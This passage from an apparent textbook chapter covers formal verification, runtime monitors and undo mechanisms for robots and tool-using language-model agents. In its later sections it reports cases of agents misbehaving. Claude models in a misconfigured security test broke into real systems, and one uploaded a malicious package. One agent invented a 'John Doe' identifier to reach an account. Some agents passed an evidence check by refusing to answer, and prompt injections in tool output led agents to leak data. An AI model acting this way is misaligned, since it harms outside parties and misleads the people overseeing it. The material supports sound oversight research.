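Building the model took about 12 person-weeks and the verification about one week. Each run of SPIN explored between 3,000 and 200,000 states in 20 seconds or less. According to the paper, the developers acknowledged that testing would not have found these errors.

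A day into the flight, the Remote Agent had met 70% of its objectives, but then a command failed because the Executive had stopped. Two of its processes were each waiting for a signal that only the other could send. The cause was the same timing error as before, in a different part of the program written after the first verification ended. More than 300 hours of system-level testing on the ground had not triggered it.

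The group that had done the first verification then tested whether a model checker could have found the fault. Some members picked out about 700 lines of suspicious code, and others modelled the code without being told where the suspected error was. By Sunday morning they had a model in which SPIN found the deadlock. The test was not entirely blind, because members of both subgroups recognised the pattern from 1997.

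This is good evidence both that model checking can find recovery failures that testing misses and that a check covers only the code in the model. The first project aimed to evaluate the technique and lacked the resources to verify the whole Executive. The researchers also simplified the code informally, so they could not rule out having removed other errors along with the details.

A deadlock is the easiest kind of trap to detect, because nothing can happen next. SPIN checks for deadlocks by default, but it would not report the warehouse's side room as one, because the robot can keep waiting there forever.

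The spacecraft itself was never trapped, because a single command, from the ground or from the probe's own fault protection, could switch the Remote Agent off. The team interrupted the experiment, found the error that afternoon and completed the remaining objectives in a six-hour run on Friday. They wrote a fix but did not send it, because they had not tested it enough and thought the deadlock was very unlikely to recur.

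### Checking decisions instead of outcomes

The Remote Agent's model left out most of the spacecraft, and Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) deliberately leave out the physical world in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*. They consider systems in which a "rational agent", a program with explicit beliefs, goals and plans, makes the high-level decisions and a conventional control system carries them out. They argue that the most important thing to verify is that the agent never deliberately chooses something it believes is unsafe.

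This changes the formula. "Nothing bad ever happens", G ¬bad, becomes G B ¬bad, where B means "the agent believes". Similarly, "something good eventually happens" becomes "the agent eventually believes that something good has happened". The method has three main stages for a single agent:

1. List everything the agent's sensors could report to it.
2. Check the agent's program against every combination of these reports, at every step.
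3. Add explicit assumptions about the world, and use them to derive what will happen outside the program.

Stage 2 requires no assumptions about how the world behaves. Suppose the warehouse robot's program moves away from the dock only if it believes that b ≥ x + 2. The model checker tries every possible sequence of position and battery readings, including a battery that reads 8, then 2, then 7. If the program never breaks its rule, engineers know that it makes the right decision given whatever the robot believes.

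Stage 3 adds the assumptions that the gauge is accurate and that each step uses one unit. Together with the robot's other rules, these imply that b ≥ x always holds. Suppose the gauge reads one unit too high. At (4, 4) it shows 5, so the robot waits for one step as if it had a unit to spare, and strands itself. The proof about its decisions is still correct; the failure comes from the false assumption about the gauge.

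Where possible, the researchers check the program itself instead of a hand-made model. For agents that run on Java, a modified Java virtual machine can try every possible execution. This avoids the translation step that took so long for the Remote Agent, but it is usually much slower than ordinary model checking. Trying every combination of reports also makes the search larger.

Dennis and colleagues apply the method to search and rescue, satellites and adaptive cruise control. The method suits cases where engineers already trust the control system and want to know whether the agent would decide as a human operator should, given the same information. It is less useful if the main danger comes from the information or the machinery. The researchers say that their guarantees cover decisions, not external effects.

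### When the model is wrong

Every proof in this section is about a model, so a robot can still get stuck if the model is wrong. Testing a real machine avoids that problem but covers far fewer situations. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, reviewed 63 studies of robot verification and concluded that testing and simulation alone cannot establish that autonomous robots are correct. Their survey leaves out mechanical and material problems, and they consider detailed models of human behaviour beyond current formal methods. A warehouse model therefore cannot predict when the worker will push the robot, though it can allow for a push at any moment.

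A conservative abstraction can add behaviour to a model but never remove any, so a proof that nothing bad happens in the model also holds for the real program. In the second Remote Agent analysis, Havelund and colleagues first kept an event counter small by making it wrap from 2 back to 0. They had not proved this harmless, and three new events in a row would have looked like none. They then used a tool that replaced the counters with true-or-false statements such as "these two counters are equal". When the tool could not determine whether a statement would still be true after a step, it let the model checker try both possibilities.

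Adding behaviour to the model is safe when checking AG but not EF, because the extra behaviour may include a recovery route that does not exist. Suppose the model records the battery only as low (0 to 2), medium (3 to 5) or high (6 to 8), and a move from medium can lead to medium or low. The model then allows the robot to drive from position 4 to the dock with the battery at "medium" all the way. A real robot starting with three units would stop one position short. To check AG EF safely, the forward search should include every step that might be possible, and the backward search should include only steps that are certainly possible. In this example, the backward search should treat "medium" as three units.

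Engineers can also detect when the model stops being accurate by using a runtime monitor, which compares what the machine does with what the model allows. One of the studies in the survey by Luckcuck and colleagues generates such monitors for robots from a formal description, and tool-using language-model agents can have monitors too. If the warehouse robot loses two units of charge in one step, its monitor can send it home at once. But a monitor reacts only after something has gone wrong. At (1, 6) the robot still has plenty of charge to return home, whereas at (4, 3) the warning comes too late, so monitoring works only if the specification also keeps some margin.

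The remaining reply is to test the assumptions. Engineers can run some tests on the model alone. In Lamport's possibility checks, for example, a model of a cash machine is wrong if it implies that nobody can press a button. Other tests require running the robot itself. If it makes 300 moves without using extra charge, its engineers can be about 95% confident that the true rate of extra charge use is below 1% per move, which implies a success rate of at least 92% for the trip to position 4. To show a success rate of 99.9% with the same confidence, they would need about 24,000 moves without extra charge use, made with a battery as old and a floor as worn as the robot will meet in service.

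## Applying the rules to language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model to choose its actions and carries them out by calling software tools, such as a booking system or a file store. An engineer can't list all its states, as they can for the warehouse robot, whose position and battery level describe it almost completely. Nobody can write down exactly how the agent chooses its actions, either. Researchers therefore learn a rough model of the agent's behavior from past runs, check a simplified plan, or look only at the calls the agent makes.

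### States and events for a tool-using agent

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) defines an agent session as a transition system. The session's events are the model's inputs and outputs, its tool calls, and the tools' results. A supervisor can block a tool call before it runs, so tool calls are controllable events. The supervisor cannot choose what a tool returns or what the user types next, so those events are uncontrollable.

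Suppose an airline's agent has to move a customer to a later flight, which takes one call to cancel the old reservation and then another to make a new one. The states in which the customer has a valid reservation are permitted and also form the return set. Between the two calls the customer has no flight, which the airline tolerates as long as the agent can still book one. Refunding a ticket that the customer has already used is a banned event. If someone else takes the last seat between the two calls, the agent may have no way back to the return set, like the robot in the side room.

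The state includes the conversation and the data behind the tools. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) points out that a record of past calls may not show whether a customer can still modify an order, so its rules can also refer to the tools' data.

The planner's tests from the warehouse do not work on this system as it stands. Calls contain names, dates and amounts with no fixed limit, so there may be infinitely many possible events. The next call can depend on the whole conversation, and nobody has a usable formula for that dependence. If a tool runs any command the model writes, a single event can also include many actions, because the whole command counts as one call.

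### Predicting a banned state from past runs

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, deal with this by keeping only the facts that the safety rule mentions. In their example, a household agent must not leave the kitchen for too long while the stove is on. Three yes-or-no facts matter: whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away longer than the limit. The method then has four steps:

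1. Run the agent many times and turn each run into a sequence of these simplified states.
2. Count how often each state follows each other state. In the example, the agent turned the stove on in 31 of 184 recorded steps from "in the kitchen, stove off", so the estimated probability is about 17%.
3. Add one to the count of every transition that the designer considers possible. A transition that never occurred in 96 steps from a state with four possible successors then gets a probability of 1/100 instead of zero.
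4. While the agent works, calculate the probability that it will never reach a banned state from its current one. If this falls below a threshold θ, intervene.

The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. The probabilistic model checker PRISM does the calculation. The monitor can either stop the agent or "reflect", which means adding a warning to the language model's prompt and letting it reconsider.

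If every state in such a chain has some path to a banned state, the agent is certain to reach one eventually, for the same reason that the warehouse robot returns to the dock with probability 1. The estimate is therefore useful only if runs can end in a safe state or the monitor computes it for a limited number of steps ahead.

Wang and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated household tasks, with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the agent and 30 recorded runs per task.

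| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Reflect, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Without a monitor, the percentages of completed and unsafe runs add up to 100%, which suggests that every run was one or the other. If so, the strictest setting stopped about four in five of the runs that would have completed their tasks. Reflection kept most of the completed tasks, but about one run in seven was still unsafe.

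The researchers also tested the monitor on a simulated car, whose driving software is not a language model. It warned before the violation in all seven scenarios. With θ = 0.7, it warned up to 38.66 seconds ahead but also raised an alarm on every safe drive. With θ = 0.3, it raised no false alarms and warned between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead, though a warning of 0.01 seconds is too short to be useful.

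Thirty runs are also too few for the method's statistical guarantee. Wang and colleagues calculate that 95% confidence in an error of at most 0.1 requires between 530 and about 100,000 runs for the household models. The weaker guarantee they use for cars requires at least 185. More runs would not make up for a missing fact. If someone asks the agent to fetch a parcel from the porch, it becomes more likely to leave the kitchen, but the three facts stay the same, so the estimate does not change.

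### Checking each call before it runs

A program can check a rule about the order of calls from a record of those calls, without a model of the agent. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) uses a record of each call's name, arguments, result and position in the run. Its rules are LTL formulas that can also include phrases such as "for every file the agent opened". Before each call runs, the program adds it to the record and checks whether any rule is now definitely broken.

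This works for "check the customer's identity before changing an order", but not for "every search is eventually followed by a citation", G(search → F cite), because the agent could still add the citation later. The program checks such liveness rules only after the run ends, when it can report a violation but not prevent one.

Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on 12 kinds of procedure, which required between 2 and 50 tool calls. The tools had names like "tool_a" and did simple arithmetic, so the models could not rely on what they already knew. Each run received a score from 0 to 1 for the weighted share of rules it obeyed. The researchers compared unaided runs with two forms of enforcement:

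- Block and warn: the program blocks a violating call and explains why, but lets it through if the agent repeats it unchanged.
- Soft block: the program ends the run after three violations of the same rule.

Block and warn raised the average scores of five models, in one case from 0.596 to 0.867, and slightly lowered the scores of two that had started high. Soft block lowered the scores of three of the seven models compared with no enforcement, because ending a run prevents the agent from correcting itself.

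The same score can serve as a training reward. After Elkoussy and Perez trained a small model with it, the share of correct answers on the full benchmark rose from 13.4% to 57.2%, and the average number of calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1. This training changes the agent's general behavior instead of catching its mistakes one by one, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will avoid them.

A language-model agent can also satisfy a rule for the wrong reason, as the robot that never left the permitted states did with AG EF permitted. In another experiment, the researchers checked whether everything an agent mentioned in an answer about a program's code had appeared in some tool result. When they told the agents to rely only on such evidence, more answers passed, but many of the extra passes were refusals, which cannot fail the check because they mention nothing.

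### Verifying a plan and then enforcing it

Checking one call at a time cannot show that the agent is heading for a dead end. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, therefore have the language model write a plan first, as a small transition system with conditions on its branches. An automatic theorem prover checks three things before any tool runs:

- Tool contracts: every call meets the tool's stated conditions.
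- Progress: every step in the plan can occur, and at every step at least one branch is open.
- Policy: every path through the plan obeys the rules.

In one example, an airline allows cancellation only within 24 hours of booking and only if the customer has not flown any part of the trip. The model writes a plan that looks up the reservation, calculates the time since booking and cancels if it is 24 hours or less. The prover rejects this plan because it never checks whether the customer has flown, and the model has to repair it. The progress check would catch a plan with one branch for "less than 24 hours" and another for "more than 24 hours", because the plan would get stuck on a booking made exactly 24 hours ago.

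The agent may still depart from its plan, so a monitor checks each call against the same rules. If the monitor blocks a call, the agent sees which steps of the plan remain. Planning ahead also makes some liveness rules enforceable. One benchmark requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. A monitor cannot force the agent to do the read, but the prover can reject any plan that could end successfully without it.

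He and colleagues tested four language models on 207 tasks, with one attempt per task, and compared the system with three other enforcement methods. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed without breaking a rule.

| Model and tasks | No enforcement | Best other method | Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, airline | 52.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, retail | 46.5% | 38.6% | 90.4% |
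| Claude Opus 4.6, files and documents | 11.6% | 9.3% | 18.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, airline | 34.0% | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, retail | 20.2% | 19.3% | 35.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, files and documents | 2.3% | 2.3% | 11.6% |

No run with Soteria broke a rule, but the rise in completed tasks is the stronger finding. The absence of violations is weaker evidence because the monitor blocks exactly the calls that the evaluation would count as violations, and the researchers corrected some of the rules while auditing the results.

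It is less clear which part of the system accounts for its results. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded 44% of the time with an unverified plan, 46% with a verified one, 50% when it could assemble plans from ready-made parts and 60% once the monitor was switched on. For Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 32%, 32%, 38% and 62%. The monitor made the largest difference for both models because they often strayed from correct plans. But the other methods also monitor calls and did worse, so the plan probably helps the agent find another route after the monitor blocks a call.

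### Checking many simulated runs together

Some dangers appear only when the agent acts. *SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) runs a household agent several times on each task in a simulator, because the same instructions can produce different actions. It merges the runs into a tree that branches wherever they diverge, then checks the tree against safety rules written in CTL. The rules either forbid a state, such as a microwave running with metal inside, or require an order of events, such as turning the stove off after use.

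The researchers don't attempt a full model check, which they consider infeasible for such complex environments. Their method finds violations but cannot rule them out. If an agent does something unsafe in one run out of ten, five runs have only about a 41% chance of revealing it.

With five runs per task, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached its goal safely in 51.7% of runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 41.2%. At the planning stage, each model had produced a safe plan that achieved the goal about 87% of the time. Zhan and colleagues attribute much of the drop to execution details, such as badly chosen coordinates and controllers without their own safety checks. But the two stages used different simulators and sets of tasks, so the size of the drop is hard to interpret.

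A formal check also gives the agent a specific error to correct. When Claude Opus 4.7 received counterexamples from the checker, its rate of safe runs rose by 10.8 percentage points, compared with 5.2 points when another copy of the model judged the runs. The judging model missed the actual hazard in nearly 83% of the unsafe runs.

### How far these rules include a way back

The main requirement in ProbGuard is AG ¬unsafe. The framework accepts other CTL formulas, but its Markov chain would be a poor basis for checking AG EF return, because Step 3 gives a positive probability to every transition the designer allows, including ones the agent has never made. The chain may therefore contain a path back that does not exist in reality, as in the example where the battery stayed at "medium" all the way to the dock.

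In a tree of recorded runs, the last state of each run has nothing after it, so EF return is true there only if that state is in the return set. AG EF return therefore means only that every run ended in the return set. A run that ended elsewhere may still have had a way back. To find out, testers would have to restart the agent from the run's last state and tell it to recover.

Enforcing a rule can itself make recovery impossible. Elkoussy and Perez warn that blocking a call partway through a transaction can leave a system in an inconsistent state. In the flight example, a monitor might allow the cancellation and then block the new booking because the agent has not confirmed the price. A safe-set planner would refuse the cancellation until it knew that the booking could follow.

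Soteria comes closest to building this in. Its ready-made cancellation plan guarantees that the reservation ends up either cancelled or unchanged. This guarantee does not automatically extend to combinations of plans. If the cancellation succeeds but the booking is then refused because the flight is full, both plans have met their guarantees and the customer has no flight. The designer has to rule out that result in the combined plan's contract. The progress check is also weaker than the path-back property, because a plan that looped forever would always have a branch open and so would pass.

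*Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) treats recovery more explicitly. It defines 30 properties for systems in which a "host agent" splits a request into sub-tasks and passes them to tools or other agents. A failed sub-task can go to "retry scheduled" or to "fallback selected", where another tool or agent takes over. If nothing works, it goes to "error". A sub-task can't leave "error" or "canceled", so AG EF completed (completion is possible from every reachable state) is false for any sub-task that can reach either one. Adding both states to the return set makes the property true if every sub-task eventually ends, but then a permanent failure counts as a successful return.

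Two of the properties begin with "It is always possible to reach a state". The one about replying to the user has the formula EF reply, which requires only that at least one path from the starting state leads to a reply. "Always possible" needs AG EF reply.

The properties also conflict when a sub-task fails permanently. A sub-task may start only after those it depends on have completed. The host agent may reply only after every sub-task has started, and every request must eventually get a reply. If a sub-task ends in "error", any sub-task that depends on it can never start, so the host agent can never reply. The host agent can avoid this only by making a new plan without the failed step. Allegrini and colleagues report no model-checking run, and one that included a permanent failure would have exposed the conflict.

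### Errors in translating rules into logic

A checker tests the formula that someone wrote, even if it differs from the rule they meant. The missing AG and the misplaced negation in the epoxy-floor formula were both errors of this kind. Language models now do much of the work of translating rules into formulas. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) call this translation the bottleneck of the field in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a systematic review of 38 studies. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL, a language for describing planning problems, had the right meaning.

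Zhan and colleagues found better results for single household rules. The larger models they tested produced an LTL formula equivalent to the correct one between 66.0% and 84.5% of the time, while the smaller models did so less than 30% of the time. Almost all the best models' incorrect formulas were grammatical, so a syntax check would not have caught them.

Even at the best of these rates, a model would probably make mistakes somewhere in a full set of rules. Soteria's airline rules have 24 formulas. If a model got each one right 84.5% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all 24 right only about 2% of the time. He and colleagues therefore had people compare the formulas with the written policy clause by clause, which took a few hours per benchmark. They still found mistakes when they later audited the results.

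### What enforcement costs

Dantas and colleagues also report results from *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), which tested two small open models on simulated airline and retail customer service. Enforcement stopped 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents finished under 5% of their tasks correctly and without breaking a rule. Under the strictest checks, the model running the agent also acted as a verifier, which read the rules and could reject any proposed call.

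| Model and tasks | Completed, no verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed, with verifier | Completed safely, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The agents were hardly ever both safe and successful even without enforcement, so enforcement did not cause the low figures. The verifier mostly failed to help. Its clearest drawback was the extra computing, since agents with verification and planning steps used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes.

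The 94% figure also applies only to GPT-OSS-20B on the retail tasks. That model used made-up identifiers in 93.7% of all episodes there, so the 94% figure evidently leaves out most of those violations. In one case, a customer hesitated to share personal details, and the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The tool accepted this and gave the agent access to an account. Sah and colleagues recommend a fixed program that rejects any identifier that did not come from an earlier tool result.

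They also conclude that agents rarely recover after a block. But in runs with a verifier, agents completed 18.7% of tasks when the only problem was a rejected call and 21.3% when there were no problems. The agents failed most tasks even without problems, and the rejections seem to have made only a small difference.

The review gives seven of its nine main claims, including this one, its lowest certainty rating, "Very Low", so further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures. Soteria already reports a substantially different result, in which a much stronger model completed 88% of airline tasks without a violation on a related benchmark.

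Enforcement can still reduce success. In He and colleagues' tests on retail tasks, the three enforcement methods other than Soteria lowered the rate of violation-free success in 11 of 12 combinations of method and model. Soteria also lowered Claude Opus 4.6's completion rate on the file and document tasks, from 30.2% without enforcement (ignoring violations) to 18.6%.

How blocking a call affects task success depends on what the call would have done. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes small programs that check a call's arguments against the database before the call runs. These programs improved both safety and task success, because they blocked wrong changes to the database that could have made the task impossible to finish.

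### When the boundary is not where its builders think

All these methods assume that the designers are right about the agent's surroundings. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four cases in which this assumption failed. Anthropic's Claude models were taking cybersecurity tests and had been told that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real systems. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

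In the intended design, every system the agent could reach was a permitted target, because nothing led out of the simulation. The real environment had a transition out of the simulation that the design lacked. A model checker could not have found this transition, because model checkers search only the transitions in the model. A monitor with the rule "attack only simulated systems" would not have helped either if it treated every system the agent could reach as simulated.

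Testers can check a test environment's network boundary by trying to contact an outside address from inside it, and starting the test only if the attempt fails. This check covers only the addresses and routes they try. A firewall that blocks all outgoing connections by default is safer, because nobody has to think of each route in advance. Its settings can still be wrong, so testers also need to try the connection with the firewall in place, and again whenever someone changes the network.

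## Undoing what a software agent has done

An agent that passes every check can still make a call that its user regrets, perhaps because a rule was wrong or the user changed their mind. What happens next depends on whether anyone can undo the call.

### Reversible actions in planning

In planning research, an action is reversible in a state if some sequence of further actions leads back to exactly that state. Morak, Chrpa and colleagues (2020) generalized this definition in *On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning*. They call an action φ-reversible if such a sequence exists for every state that satisfies a condition φ and allows the action. If the same sequence works in all those states, the action is uniformly reversible, and the sequence is its reverse plan.

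Suppose the warehouse robot waits once at (2, 4), which takes it to (2, 3). It can return to (2, 4) by driving to the dock, charging, driving back out to (2, 6) and waiting twice. If it waits at (2, 2), it can no longer reach the dock, so it can't undo the wait. At position 2, waiting is reversible if the battery level is between 3 and 6, but it isn't uniformly reversible, because the number of waits at the end depends on the original level.

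If every action an agent takes is reversible, it can always return to its starting state, so the path-back property holds if that state is in the return set. But an agent can keep a way back without being able to undo everything. For example, the charger always fills the battery to eight units, so if the robot leaves the dock with seven, it can never be there with exactly seven again, but this does no harm.

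Chrpa, Faber and Morak (2021), in *Universal and Uniform Action Reversibility*, describe an algorithm that finds a reverse plan together with the states in which it works. Suppose one-way roads lead from A to B, from B to C and from C to A, and a truck can enter a place only if it is free. The algorithm undoes the drive from A to B as follows:

1. It records what the drive requires (the truck is at A, and B is free) and what is true afterwards (the truck is at B, B is occupied, and A is free).
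2. It picks a next action that the known facts allow, such as driving from B to C. This requires C to be free, which it doesn't know, so it adds "C is free" to the starting requirements.
3. It picks the drive from C to A, which is possible because A is free.
4. All the starting requirements now hold again, so it stops. The reverse plan works whenever the truck starts at A, A is occupied, and B and C are free.

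The published algorithm guesses each action, so a real program has to search for the right ones.

If trucks never block each other, this plan works wherever the drive from A to B is possible. Chrpa and colleagues considered actions that change only variables mentioned in their own preconditions. They proved that one plan can undo such an action in every state where the action is possible exactly when some reverse plan involves only those variables. A plan that involved another variable would need it to have a particular value or leave it with one, so the plan would fail if that variable had started with a different value. A program looking for a reverse plan can therefore ignore all other variables, which makes the search much smaller.

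The general problem is harder. *Non-deterministic Action Reversibility* (Med, Morak and colleagues, 2025) settled most of the cases in which actions have uncertain results. *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2026) studied general actions such as "load any package into any truck".

| Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Can the agent undo an action with a certain result? | PSPACE-complete |
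| Results are uncertain: might the agent be able to undo the action? | PSPACE-complete |
| Results are uncertain: can the agent be sure of undoing it, retrying if necessary? | EXPTIME-complete |
| The same, with one policy for every starting state | Between EXPTIME and NEXPTIME |
| Can the agent undo a general action on a fixed set of objects? | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Can it do so for any set of objects and any condition φ? | Undecidable |

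The first result means that checking whether an action is reversible is as hard as planning itself. "Undecidable" means that no program can answer every case correctly. The difficulty in the last row comes from allowing any logical condition φ. If one plan must work in every state, the question for general actions is only PSPACE-complete, because the program can again ignore most of the world.

### Exact undo, compensation and no remedy

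The planning definition requires only that a reverse plan exists, not that the agent knows which one to use. Suppose an agent overwrites a file of notes. The action is reversible by this definition because typing the old notes back in would restore the file, but the agent can't do that unless it still has the old text.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for an exact undo:

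- A version history or a copy made before the call contains the complete earlier state.
- The agent already has permission to write that state back, without anyone else's help.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

If an agent can't exactly undo an action, it may still be able to compensate for it by taking another action that leads to an acceptable state. A refund compensates for a mistaken payment, but the customer was still without the money for a while, and both transactions stay on the bank statement.

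Waghmare and Sufi use five classes, each with a suggested policy:

| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | The call changes nothing | Act |
| R1 | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then tell the user |
| R2 | The agent can compensate at a limited, known cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
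| R4 | Nothing can reverse or make up for the effect | Never act without authorization |

Three common tool calls show how the classes work. The first appears twice, because its class depends on whether there is a saved copy.

| Call | Possible remedy | What remains | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrite a private file, with a saved copy | Write the copy back | Nothing, if nobody has used or edited the file since | R1 |
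| Overwrite a private file, without a copy | None | The loss of the old contents | R4 |
| Give a contractor access to a folder | Withdraw the access | Whatever the contractor has read or copied | R3 |
| Send an email to a customer | Send a correction | The customer's knowledge of the first email | R4 |

Waghmare and Sufi put all changes to access rights in R3, even those the agent could reverse a second later. An agent that removes its own access may need an administrator to restore it.

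*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) classifies sending an email as compensable, because the agent can send a correction. This is reasonable for an email that gives the wrong meeting time, but a correction can't make up for sending someone's medical records to a stranger. The right class depends on the email's content as well as the tool that sends it.

### Labelling real tools

Waghmare and Sufi used AI to help draft classes for 536 tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect language models to software. They put 333 in R0 because these only read information. Of the other 203, they put 115 in R4 and only 31 in R1.

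These labels are uncertain. Sufi later reviewed a sample of the tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, and 75 of the 148 ratings matched the draft. The disagreement was greatest for R1, the class in which an agent may change things without asking first. The review included all 31 R1 tools and moved 30 to a higher class.

The protocol has its own labels, such as "read-only" and "destructive", but they can't express compensation. Waghmare and Sufi converted these labels into classes for 481 tools, and the results differed from their own classifications for 118. For 61 of those tools, the difference changed whether the agent would have to ask for approval.

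They also applied the classes to 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some runs contained attacks, in which a tool's output included text meant to make the agent do something harmful. They could link 29 successful attacks to a specific call. A simple rule of asking before every change would have paused 18 of those calls, while their system would have paused all 29. The 11 calls the simple rule missed all fetched a web page, which can leak private data through the address the agent requests.

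The classes did not reduce interruptions. In 1,209 runs without an attack, the system would have asked for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for the simple rule. Of the 770 such runs that succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a pause. The recordings can't show what the agent or its user would have done after a pause.

### Finding a way back before acting

A class says whether recovery is possible, but not how to carry it out. POLAR, a system that Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, designed for small models, looks for a recovery path before each call that would change something:

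1. It reads the current state from the database.
2. It searches a handwritten list of which tools can undo which others, and assembles a sequence that should reverse the call.
3. It gives each step in the sequence a score from 0 to 1. An exact undo scores w, the list author's confidence in the entry. Compensation scores w(1 − l), where l stands for what the agent can't recover, such as a cancellation fee. An irreversible effect scores 0.
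4. It takes the lowest score in the sequence and blocks the call if this is below 0.80.

For example, if w is 0.9 and l is 0.05, the score is 0.855, so the call goes ahead. If l is 0.2, the score is 0.72, and POLAR blocks the call.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. The average task-completion score rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and company. On the airline tasks, it rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for four models and fell for the two strongest. On the retail tasks, the score of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR blocked 150 of that model's attempts to process a return. Customers often have good reason to return things, so processing a return can be the right action even though it is hard to reverse.

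It is unclear whether the recovery paths caused the gains. In one airline test, POLAR could use only exact undos. The airline's list contained none, so POLAR blocked almost every change. The score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. The gains may therefore come from blocking risky calls in general. The researchers also never tested the recovery paths by running them.

### Transactions and compensating actions

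A database transaction either completes all its steps or has no effect. An agent that uses several outside services usually can't work this way, because each service makes its change immediately. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga, a method for long tasks in which each step has a compensating action. If a step fails, the program runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order.

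The order in which an agent undoes its actions matters. Suppose an agent creates a folder and then moves the only copy of a report into it. If the agent undoes the folder's creation first, it may delete the report along with the folder.

Kang and colleagues describe two agent systems that use this idea. SagaLLM prepares the compensating actions when it builds the workflow, and runs them in reverse order if something fails. STRATUS repairs cloud services in small transactions. Its "Undo Agent" keeps a stack of the actions taken, and the system decides whether to keep or reverse each transaction based on a measure of how severe the problem is.

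Compensation can fail too. In the earlier flight example, the agent would compensate for the cancellation by rebooking the old seat, which is impossible if someone else has taken it. If the airline allows a customer to hold both reservations, the agent can avoid this problem by booking the new flight before cancelling the old one, so that the customer always has a valid reservation. Zhai and colleagues likewise recommend delaying irreversible steps as long as possible.

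They also propose a method, the Revision Absorber, for handling instructions that the user changes while the agent is working. It looks for the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions. The agent keeps everything before that action, undoes or compensates for the rest where it can, and plans again. In one test, the user changed an indoor dinner to an outdoor barbecue after nine steps. The agent kept eight of them and compensated for one.

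The researchers compared this method with simpler responses, using DeepSeek-V3 and simulated tools. Another language model rated the results from 1 to 5.

| Response to the new instructions | Quality | Discarded actions per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo everything and start again | 3.17 | 11.41 | 116,600 |
| Revision Absorber | 3.07 | 0.78 | 136,800 |
| Continue with the new instructions, undoing nothing | 2.78 | 0 | 137,000 |
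| Ignore the new instructions | 1.99 | 0 | 110,000 |

The difference in quality between the first two is small enough to be due to chance. The Revision Absorber discarded far less work than a restart but used more tokens, so its advantage is disturbing the outside world less. With GPT-4o-mini, it scored only 0.03 higher than undoing nothing. The published algorithm also undoes the oldest action first, which would fail in the folder example.

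### How a rollback can do harm

Zhai and colleagues divide an agent's state into the information it holds and the changes it has made in the world. A program can always restore the earlier information by cutting the conversation record back to a previous point, but it can't always reverse the changes. Restoring only the information can cause new mistakes.

Suppose an agent has to pay a €500 invoice. The program saves a checkpoint, the agent pays, and then the program crashes and restarts the agent from the checkpoint. The restarted agent remembers the invoice as unpaid, so it pays again, and the supplier now has €1,000. The mistake comes from the rollback, since each payment was reasonable given what the agent knew.

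One way to stop a restored agent from repeating a payment is to keep a record of payments outside the checkpoint and make the agent check it before paying. Waghmare and Sufi mention a system called ACRFence, which records irreversible effects to limit what an agent can repeat after a restore. Another way is to give each payment a unique reference number, so the payment service can reject duplicates.

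A rollback can also destroy other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent's tool edit a file, sometimes changed the file again afterwards, and then tried three ways of undoing the first edit. Each result in this table was the same for all four test files:

| Later change | Restore the whole old file | Restore only if nothing has changed since | Merge the versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Restores the file | Restores the file | Restores the file |
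| In another paragraph | Erases the later change | Leaves the file alone | Removes only the agent's edit |
| On the same line | Erases the later change | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |

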